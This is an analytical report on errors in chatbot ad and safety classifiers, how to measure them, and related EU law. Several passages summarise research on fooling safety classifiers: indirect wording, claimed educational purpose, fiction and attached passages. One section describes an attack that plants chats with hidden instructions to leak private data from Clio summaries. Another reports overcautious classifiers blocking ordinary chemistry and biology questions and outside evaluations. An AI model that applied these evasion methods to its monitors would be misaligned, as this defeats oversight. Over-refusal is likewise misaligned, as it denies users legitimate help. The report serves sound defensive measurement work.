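Most misleading framing is innocent, as when people write "asking for a friend" because they are ashamed. OpenAI's ad policy protects friends too, so a classifier that followed it would withhold the ad whether or not the friend existed. But a classifier could fail to do this if it had learned to look for "I" and "my". *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that chatbots gave stronger warnings about books when the user wrote in the first person than when the prompt mentioned "a concerned parent". The study measured chatbots' replies, so it only hints at how a classifier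 might behave.

### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

A classifier can't check a user's claim that they are a nurse, or that the widow in the chat is a character in a novel. How much weight such a claim deserves depends on who would make it falsely.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that a tool gate restricts, and 10 of them mean harm. If 30% of the honest users mention a job that explains the question, and 30% of the harmful users invent one, mentioning a job doesn't change the probability that a user means harm. But if 90% of the harmful users invent a job because they have heard that it works, then 9 of the 306 people who mention one mean harm, or 2.9%, compared with 1% of all users. Mentioning a job is then a slight reason for suspicion.

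Few people have any reason to lie to influence which ads they see, so an ad gate can be designed to treat most statements as true. That isn't safe for a tool gate, because people may lie to get access to the tool, so it makes sense for OpenAI to verify the identity of security professionals.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts. If a word appears mostly in training texts labelled harmful, the classifier may rely on the word instead of the text's meaning. *InjecGuard* (2024) found this in software that looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Two advanced detectors flagged a harmless sentence that contained the word "ignore".

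Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a broader shortcut based on how bluntly a request is worded. Karne measured how the internal activations of one classifier, Qwen3Guard, changed on average as requests became blunter. Adding that change to the activations for indirect harmful requests, without altering their text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A change computed only from harmless requests raised it to 96%, so the classifier was evidently treating directness itself as a sign of harm.

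### Stories, lessons and ads

Under OpenAI's rule, an educational or fictional framing does not automatically allow an ad. This is easy to justify for brand-unsafe subjects, since an airline won't want its ad under a gory scene, even one from a novel. The rule is harder to apply to personal vulnerability, because the policy protects a "real person" and the classifier has to infer whether a character is really the user.

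Suppose a user asks for help with a story about a woman whose husband left on Sunday, then asks what the woman should write to her manager on Monday morning. The story may describe the user's own separation, in which case a classifier that treats it as fiction may allow an ad beside it. Ignoring fictional framing would prevent this error, but it will also block ads in conversations with novelists, teachers and students who aren't writing about themselves.

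The better default depends on how many of these chats are disguised. If 50 out of 1,000 fictional or educational chats about grief are really about the user, accepting every frame misses 50 chats, while ignoring every frame raises 950 false alarms. A gate with the 60% threshold implied by Copilot's training rewards would disregard the frame only if more than 40% of such chats were disguised. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives to the two errors or an estimate of how many chats are disguised. Its wording allows judgments based on detail, and a request for an email that the user could send on Monday is a better clue to whether a chat is about the user than the word "story".

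### How far do the scores move?

The published measurements come from classifiers that look for harmful content, not from ad or memory gates. Karne's is one of the clearest. It used 647 harmful requests, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, then counted how many of the harmful requests it flagged:

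| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The gpt-oss-safeguard model was the most consistent but caught the fewest blunt requests. The chatbot behind the classifiers answered 340 of the indirect requests and only 12 of the blunt ones, so the classifiers and the chatbot were both weakest against indirect wording. A sensitivity classifier with the same weakness would tend to miss people who are reluctant to name their illness or debt.

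Smaller changes, such as paraphrasing, can also alter a classifier's verdict. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model rephrase chatbot replies and scored each version with six safety classifiers. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for under 1% of the replies a classifier had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. These figures probably overstate the problem, because one reversal among several paraphrases was enough to count and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. On a standard test, the model that checked the paraphrases was right only 64% of the time when it called two sentences equivalent, although keeping only its most confident answers improved this.

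Framing affects some classifiers far more than others. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges by adding fixed text to chatbot replies without changing the replies themselves. Most of the judges barely changed their verdicts. But a claim of educational purpose reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful replies, compared with 0.3% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Rerunning Llama Guard 4 didn't help, because it repeated nearly all of its mistakes in all three runs. A different judge's worst error rate fell from about 20% to under 2% with a clearer rubric, which instructed it to ignore tone and grade only the content.

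Fictional style can make a classifier more or less likely to flag a reply. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting replies as stories made some safety judges pass more unsafe content but made Llama Guard slightly more likely to flag them. Rewriting replies as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

Irrelevant text can also change a classifier's scores. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests with harmless Wikipedia passages attached, much as a chatbot attaches search results. The classifiers changed their verdicts on 3% to 24% of the requests, 11% on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Attaching just one passage caused most of the effect. More reasoning and a warning about the added text helped only marginally. A gate could score the user's own words separately, but it would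 then miss disclosures in pasted text.

Irrelevant text can sway even a classifier that usually agrees with people. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that models with higher human agreement weren't always harder to sway with additions such as an apology. Companies therefore need to test for this weakness separately from human agreement.

### Harmless text with alarming words

A classifier makes a mistake if it flags a user as disclosing something sensitive because they are "dying to see Lisbon" or their phone has died. Researchers test harm classifiers for the equivalent mistake with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test.

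*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 4.0% and 4.8% for two recent classifiers on these prompts. The precision and recall it lists for Llama Guard 4 imply a rate of about 7%. But the classifier that scored 4.0% wrongly flagged 40% of the safe prompts in another dataset, so a good result on XSTest doesn't guarantee a good result on other text.

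Classifiers can wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts contain more alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite classifier wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, but it misses a lot of harmful text in other tests, so it may simply flag very little.

### What stricter classifiers cost Anthropic

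Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, the weapons classifiers described earlier. The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

| System | Traffic refused |
|---|---|
| First prototype | About 44% |
| Improved version, similar subjects | About 1.74% |
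| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| Previous design, as retested in 2026 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads request and reply together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% |

The first three figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and the rest from Cunningham and colleagues. The prototype was far too strict for everyday use. Its successor refused much less and blocked more attacks, so most of the prototype's refusals had not improved safety.

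Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the fall to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the earlier figure of 0.38. That figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it applied to a classifier with different rules. The drop is about a third when measured against the previous design as retested in 2026.

These averages also hide which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If chemistry made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that one chemistry question in twenty was refused. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier, it said users should see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms. Strict classifiers had also interfered with safety and performance testing.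 According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

### Which defences help?

**Reading the reply with the request.** A misleading request may become clear once the chatbot starts answering. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on the request and the reply with one classifier that reads both. Testers paid to break the system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous design. That is about half the rate, but a system no better than the old one would still produce two or fewer in that many attempts about a fifth of the time. The refusal rate also halved, though the new design cost more to run. Copilot's ad gate already reads replies this way. Reading the reply won't help if the misleading framing fools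 the chatbot too.

**Combining two classifiers.** If two classifiers each miss 10% of cases independently, a gate that acts when either one flags a chat misses only 1%. But their false alarms also add up, so a fair test has to hold the total false alarm rate constant. Karne did this with 344 harmful requests that the chatbot refused when they were blunt but answered in softer wording. The best single classifier let 153 through with a 1% false alarm rate. The best pair let 108 through, but its false alarm rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the single classifier would have let only 116 through. With false alarms held at 1%, flagging a request when either classifier did was never better than using the best single classifier, and averaging two scores was better for only one pair out of 21.

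Cunningham and colleagues had more success with a weighted average of the scores from a probe and a separate classifier. The combination stopped more attacks than either did alone at the same refusal rate, probably because the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well. A company should therefore check how much two classifiers' mistakes overlap before paying to run both.

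**Training on varied wording.** Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on several versions of the same requests. The table shows its recall on indirect harmful requests that the chatbot had answered and that were not in the training data, along with two false alarm rates.

| Training data | Recall | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless text with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
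| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When its training data included only harmful examples of indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a warning sign. Adding harmless examples mostly fixed this, but the classifier still flagged harmless text containing alarming words much more often than it originally had. An ad gate would need similar pairs of examples, such as a real bereavement and a fictional one written in the same style. Pinneri and Louizos trained classifiers to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. This made verdicts change less often between paraphrases and slightly improved accuracy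 for five of the six classifiers.

**Using account history.** A single misleading message may get past the classifier, but repeated attempts are harder to hide. If a business that builds products on OpenAI's models repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, OpenAI cuts off the business's access to the model, usually for seven days. Businesses can give each user an anonymous identifier so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business.

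Account history filters out random false alarms well. Someone who sends 200 requests a week, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, would expect one about every ten weeks. But at the same volume, a toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger the classifier 5% of the time would get ten a week and look like a persistent offender. The penalty can also be hard to undo, since OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. Using account history for an ad gate also brings back the privacy risk of storing what users have revealed.

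## How can error rates be measured when sensitive conversations are rare and private?

A company can check its false alarms by rereading the conversations its classifier marked. In the first section's example, the classifier marked 64,000 of a million conversations, and 19,000 of those marks were wrong. A reviewer who read 300 marked conversations chosen at random would find about 89 false alarms, enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. The 5,000 misses are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 936,000 conversations the classifier did not mark. Only one in 187 of those is sensitive, so reading 300 would usually turn up a couple of misses at most.

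Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show how much a company can overlook if it never searches for misses. They ran a simple keyword filter for toxic comments on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. They could calculate this second figure, called recall, because people had already labelled every comment, whereas a chatbot company has to estimate it from a sample.

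### Auditing the conversations that passed

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 unmarked conversations chosen at random and find 11 misses, or 0.55%. With so few misses, chance matters a lot. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of such audits, runs from 0.27% to 0.98%. Across all 936,000 unmarked conversations, that is between about 2,600 and 9,200 misses. The classifier caught 45,000 sensitive conversations, so:

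recall = 45,000 / (45,000 + misses) = 83% to 95%

After reading 2,000 private conversations, the company still can't tell whether its classifier misses one sensitive conversation in twenty or one in six. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the share of misses to within 20% of its true value, which here would require reading about 18,000 conversations.

Reviewers can do better by using the classifier's scores, since misses should be more common just below the threshold. Suppose 36,000 of the unmarked conversations scored between 0.2 and the threshold of 0.5, and the other 900,000 scored below 0.2. Reviewers read 500 from the higher band and 1,500 from the lower one, and find 50 misses and 2 misses respectively. Each conversation they read in the higher band represents 72 conversations, and each one in the lower band represents 600, so the estimated total is:

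50 × 72 + 2 × 600 = 4,800 misses

This method, called stratified sampling, narrows the interval for recall from 12 points wide to 8, or about 85% to 93%, for the same amount of reading. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the scores are poor, although poor scores widen the interval.

The gains vary in practice. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, which is close to what a topic gate does. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favoured high-risk cases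 within each band. On one set of images, 100 labels chosen this way were worth nearly 900 random ones, but on credit card data each label was worth only about 1.4 random ones.

Pinterest has used a related method every day for over a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that favouring items with high risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In their simulation, choosing items in proportion to their scores narrowed the interval around the estimate by about 46%, but favouring high scores too strongly, by using the fourth power of the score, made it almost three times as wide again.

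In the worked example, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two misses in the lower band, because each stands for 600 conversations. The classifier labelled these misses as ordinary with high confidence, as it might when a woman asks whether a shop will refund an unopened pram. Reviewers who read only conversations near the threshold would never see them.

By the *rule of three*, when *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If reviewers found no misses in 2,000 random unmarked conversations, up to 0.15% of all unmarked conversations could still be misses. That is about 1,400 misses, so recall would be at least 97%. This would be an excellent result for a category that makes up 5% of conversations, but the same check would give a much weaker lower bound on recall for a rarer category.

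### When only one case in a thousand is sensitive

Some of the most important categories are far rarer than 5%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages were lower, at 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania.

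The table shows how a classifier with 90% recall would perform at shares like these, first with the example's 2% false alarm rate and then with a much lower one.

| Share truly sensitive | Example | Precision, 2% false alarm rate | Precision, 0.1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | First section's example | 70% | 98% |
| 0.15% | Users with signs of suicidal planning | 6% | 57% |
| 0.05% | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | 2% | 31% |
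| 0.01% | Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.4% | 8% |

At a prevalence of 0.15%, the classifier would correctly mark 1,350 cases in a million and wrongly mark nearly 20,000. That would be acceptable for an ad gate, since the company would lose about 2% of its ad space. A system that alerted parents would frighten about 15 families for every one it was right to contact, unless people checked the cases first.

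OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change its figures significantly. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it did not publish the recall or false alarm rate of the system behind its estimates. If that system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000, it would report a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had expressed a suicidal thought. OpenAI may well have checked for this, but without published error rates, its figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

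Rarity also makes an audit for misses less informative. At a prevalence of 0.15%, there would be only 150 misses among about 979,000 unmarked conversations, and a random audit of 2,000 would find none about three-quarters of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with nearly 1,500 misses, so recall could be as low as 48%. Estimating the number of misses to within 20% would take more than 600,000 conversations. No company is going to have people read that many, so for rare categories it has to rely on scores, machine labels or both.

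### Working back from the share marked

The share of conversations that a classifier marks is not the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If a company knows how often the classifier makes each error, it can correct for both with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true prevalence and q is the share marked. Se is the sensitivity, another word for recall, and Sp is the specificity, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier correctly passes. In the example, q is 6.4%, Se is 90% and Sp is 98%:

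p = (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88 = 5%

The numerator subtracts the 2% false alarm rate from the share marked, and dividing by the denominator scales up the result to account for misses.

The correction works well here because the share marked is much larger than the false alarm rate. But at a true prevalence of 0.15%, the same classifier marks 2.13% of conversations, nearly all of them wrongly. If reviewers then estimate the false alarm rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.26%, and if they estimate it at 2.2%, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

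*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for when correcting machine labels is more precise than having people label a random sample. For the example's classifier, the correction needs about 37% fewer human labels than random sampling at a prevalence of 5%, but about 17 times as many at 0.15%. For rare categories, the correction would be worth using only if the classifier raised far fewer false alarms.

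Pinterest reports its uncorrected figure when errors are small. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the formula once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false alarm rate is nearly a third of the measured prevalence, so the correction is needed.

Reusing Se and Sp values measured in one language can give the wrong prevalence in another. Suppose a company measured them in English and applied them to Bengali, where the classifier's Se was only 50%. If 5% of Bengali conversations were sensitive, the classifier would mark 4.4% of all Bengali conversations as sensitive, and the formula would give a prevalence of 2.7%. The company would conclude that Bengali speakers rarely discuss sensitive subjects, when its classifier was missing half of those conversations.

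Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when language models graded other models' answers. One grader's value for the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, was 0.53 on one model's biology answers and 0.18 on another's. Reusing error rates across the two models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which is better. A smaller denominator also magnifies any error in the rates, so the correction is least reliable for the weakest classifiers.

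The formula is no use if the gate never marks anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on a chatbot that took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects and the check flagged none. The language model behind the check had often described the problems in its notes, but the developers had not connected those notes to the check. A sensitivity classifier could similarly score a conversation correctly while the ad still appears, so an audit should record what the gate did as well as the score.

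### Letting a language model read more

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines many machine labels with a few human ones, but it doesn't require separate estimates of Se and Sp. A language model acts as a judge and labels a large sample. People label a small sample that the judge has also read, and the difference between them shows how far to adjust the judge's result. In the form given by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

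estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate on the small sample)

Suppose a judge reads 200,000 unmarked conversations and labels 0.64% of them sensitive. On another 2,000, the judge labels 13 as sensitive and people label 11, so the judge's rate is 0.10 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 0.54%, or about 5,050 misses, which gives a recall of 90%. If the judge and the people disagreed about only four of the 2,000 conversations, the interval for recall would be roughly 87% to 93%, compared with 83% to 95% from the human labels alone.

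Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the share of sensitive conversations in the small sample differs from the share in live traffic, for example because someone added extra examples of grief to a test set. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the sample and in live traffic. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a company with fresh random samples, while Rogan–Gladen is safer for one with an old, carefully chosen test set.

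Newer methods also choose which items people should label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method on headlines, and it needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the next best method. Its intervals remain valid if a company checks them repeatedly as labels come in, which would suit daily monitoring. However, 55% of the headlines were misinformation, so the saving may not carry over to something as rare as a missed disclosure.

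All of this depends on people reading some conversations that neither the classifier nor the judge marked. Having them confirm only the judge's finds, as in the Ash study described earlier, would take less work, but it would overstate recall, especially if the judge overlooks many of the classifier's misses. Suppose the classifier has caught 45,000 sensitive conversations and missed 5,000, so its true recall is 90%. If the judge finds 90% of the misses, the company would estimate recall at 91%. If the judge has trouble with the same indirect messages as the classifier and finds only 40%, the estimate rises to 96%.

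Language models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two chatbot replies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

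These tests did not involve sensitive conversations, but there is little reason to expect better results on them. GPT-5 would be a particularly poor choice for auditing Copilot's ad gate, because Microsoft used GPT-5's explanations to train the gate and to decide which human labels to drop. A very different kind of judge should help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, although a mixed panel was slightly less accurate overall than the three leading models.

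Human labels on a random sample correct the judge's bias, but a poor judge still adds little precision. If the judge flagged only 4 of the 11 misses that people found, prediction-powered inference would add the other 7 back, but the confidence interval would be only about a fifth narrower than one from the human labels alone.

### Messages, chats, users or ads?

An error rate also depends on what the company counts. In OpenAI's figures, possible signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among weekly users as among messages, because even a user who sends hundreds of messages is counted if one of them shows these signs.

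In the 40-turn chat about Croatia, three turns concern the father's cancer. The gate might block ads on the first and third of these turns but allow one on the second.

| Unit | Result for this chat | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Two of three sensitive turns caught | Comparing classifiers | Long chats dominate |
| Chat | A miss if every sensitive turn must be protected, otherwise a catch | Testing hold rules | Depends on the definition |
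| User | One person saw a misplaced ad | Measuring who is affected | Requires linking a person's chats |
| Ad shown | One misplaced ad | Informing advertisers | Can hide low recall |

Counting ads is the easiest method for a company, which can draw a random sample of the ads it showed and read the chats around them. It also makes the gate look most accurate. In the example of a million conversations, if ads are equally likely on every conversation the gate allows, about 0.5% of ads appear beside a sensitive one. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, the gate would miss half of all sensitive conversations, but the share of ads beside them would rise only to 2.6%. The company could still truthfully say that 97% of its ads were well placed.

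A low error rate per chat can still mean a high chance of error per user. Someone who is seriously ill might have 20 sensitive chats in a month. If the gate has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, and a fifth of the missed chats carry an ad, each chat has a 2% chance of a misplaced ad, but the chance of at least one over the month is 33%. Dobi and colleagues also treat the share of views that break Pinterest's rules and the share of users who see at least one violation as separate measures.

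The unit also affects the confidence interval. Messages in one chat tend to be right or wrong together, so 2,000 messages from 100 chats contain much less information than 2,000 from different chats. If errors within a chat have a correlation of 0.2, the sample contains only about as much information as 420 independent messages. The simplest solutions are to sample one message per chat or to calculate the interval from whole chats. Rates for different units shouldn't be pooled. Zhang and colleagues counted recurring problems in one batch, individual defects in another and whole conversations in a third, and declined to combine the results into a single recall figure.

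### Getting labels without exposing private chats

Auditing a classifier for misses intrudes on users' privacy. To find 11 missed disclosures, reviewers have to read 1,989 other conversations that give no cause for concern, and the 11 are the ones users would least want a stranger to see. Companies and researchers have three main ways to limit this intrusion.

Researchers can ask people to export and share their ChatGPT history. The conversations are real, and the donors have agreed to the study and could explain what they meant. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people donated 138,000 conversations, but only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity could take part. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes its donors as a convenience sample of paid crowdworkers who were willing to share.

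People who donate their chats may differ from other users in how often they have sensitive conversations. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), some users of the chatbot service Character.AI donated their chats. People who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, which would make sensitive conversations look too common. But donors could remove passages first, and they probably removed some of the most sensitive ones, which would have the opposite effect. Small panels are also of little use for rare categories. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, a panel of 300 would on average include fewer than one person with signs of suicidal planning in any given week.

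Donation doesn't remove the privacy risk either. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) describes software that removed names and contact details in the donor's browser before upload. The researchers still decided not to publish the conversations, because a combination of life events can identify someone even without a name.

Testers can simulate users by writing the conversations themselves or having a language model play the user. This exposes nobody's private chats. Unlike with real chats, the tester also knows what the user is leaving unsaid, so simulation is the best way to measure recall on implicit disclosures.

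Test conversations can't show how common implied disclosures are in real use. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of stated disclosures and 60% of implied ones. If a tenth of real disclosures are implied, it catches 94% overall, but if half are, it catches only 79%. Testers also tend to choose difficult cases. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic.

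A company can protect users' privacy by having language models read real conversations and showing people only summaries of large groups of them. The best-documented system for this is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final check looks for private information. An auditor could look for missed conversations by running such a system on those the classifier didn't flag and checking for a group with a title like "coping with a parent's cancer".

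This method could reveal a large, consistent blind spot but is poorly suited to counting rare misses. For the 0.15% category, a sample of 100,000 unmarked conversations would contain only about 15 misses. Even if they all formed their own group, the system would discard it for being too small. The first model might also miss the same implied disclosures as the classifier and describe the woman's question about the pram as a question about refunds.

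The summaries can also leak private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats that contained hidden instructions and were designed to be grouped with the target's. The resulting summary revealed the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. In August 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and reported that a third-party privacy test had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this test did not cover an attacker who both plants chats and reads the published summaries. Such an attack on the live system could require millions of planted chats, so it is unlikely to be common, but the risk is a good reason to be careful about publishing summaries about illness.

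The company can offset some of these weaknesses by combining methods, because it already has the classifier's scores for every conversation. If the gate marks 9% of donors' conversations but only 6.4% of all conversations, donors probably discuss sensitive subjects more than most users do. The company can then weight the donated conversations so that their mix of scores matches live traffic. This corrects for donors who talk about illness unusually often, but not for anything they deleted before donating.

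## What should companies report, and what does the law already require?

A company that used the methods in the previous section could publish its gate's error rate. EU law comes closest to requiring this, but lawmakers wrote it with social media and search engines in mind.

### Does the EU already ask for an error rate?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online services handle what their users post. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated moderation, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

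Article 15 of the DSA covers an ad gate only if the gate does content moderation, which the DSA defines as detecting and addressing illegal content or content that breaks the service's terms. Most of what an ad gate does probably falls outside that definition. For example, if a woman tells ChatGPT about her father's cancer, her message breaks no rule, and withholding an ad doesn't affect the message. A memory gate that keeps a diagnosis from being saved is probably outside Article 15 too.

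Some classifiers may be exceptions. OpenAI also keeps ads away from content that violates its usage policies, and detecting such content is arguably moderation. Moving suspected hackers to a weaker model is even closer to moderation. The reporting requirement thus covers classifiers that detect wrongdoing more clearly than those that detect vulnerability. Reviewing the ads themselves probably counts as moderation too, since advertisers supply them. OpenAI might have to publish an error rate for rejecting misleading loan ads, but not for showing honest ones to people about to lose their homes.

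Even where Article 15 applies, companies can answer it vaguely. In its report for 2024, under the heading on accuracy and possible error, OpenAI described a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test but gave no starting point, so readers can't work out the error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight, but the data are in accompanying spreadsheets. ChatGPT had no ads in 2025, so the report for 2026 is the first that could cover the ad gate.

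### Which chatbots face the stricter rules?

The DSA has a stricter tier for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this tier on August 31, 2026, as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply. The decision covered no other chatbot. Google Search has been in this tier since 2023, so AI Mode should fall under Google's existing duties.

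It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision is based on the 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, but many chats never use web search. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess.

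They also expect that OpenAI will have to include its ad system in that assessment, which must cover effects on minors and on mental well-being. This is the most promising legal route to an error rate, because it is hard to assess the risk of showing ads to distressed people without estimating how often it happens. But the DSA doesn't require a figure, so OpenAI could describe its safeguards without giving one.

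The other new duties are less useful than they seem. OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of its ads, but the archive will not include the conversations the ads appeared beside, so nobody can use it to find misses. Approved researchers can request internal data to study such risks, and a sample of gate decisions would be a good first request. Very large platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but that duty may not apply to ChatGPT, which is in the tier as a search engine rather than a platform.

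### Ads based on sensitive data

Article 26(3) of the DSA bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. The categories come from Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership and sexual orientation. According to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the EU's data protection board believes the ban applies even when a user explicitly consents.

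This rule resembles the ad gate, but it restricts what an ad is based on, not where it appears, so an untargeted suitcase ad under a question about chemotherapy would not break it. Its list also leaves out grief, debt, divorce and homelessness. Meta's seven excluded topics closely match that list, which may explain why they have the same gaps.

Third, the ban may not cover private chats. The official text published by the Council of the EU places it in a section for online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. That definition clearly includes Facebook but probably not a private conversation with ChatGPT, although it might include ChatGPT's public catalogue of custom chatbots.

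The GDPR applies either way. Article 9 forbids a company to process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice has read this broadly in three rulings that matter for implicit disclosures:

- **2022, a Lithuanian case:** the name of an official's partner is sensitive data if it indirectly reveals the official's sexual orientation.
- **2023, Meta against Germany's competition authority:** data about visits to websites on sensitive subjects can be protected whether or not the inference is correct, and whether or not the company wanted to make it.
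- **2024, a German pharmacy:** an order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if it is only probable that the buyer will take it.

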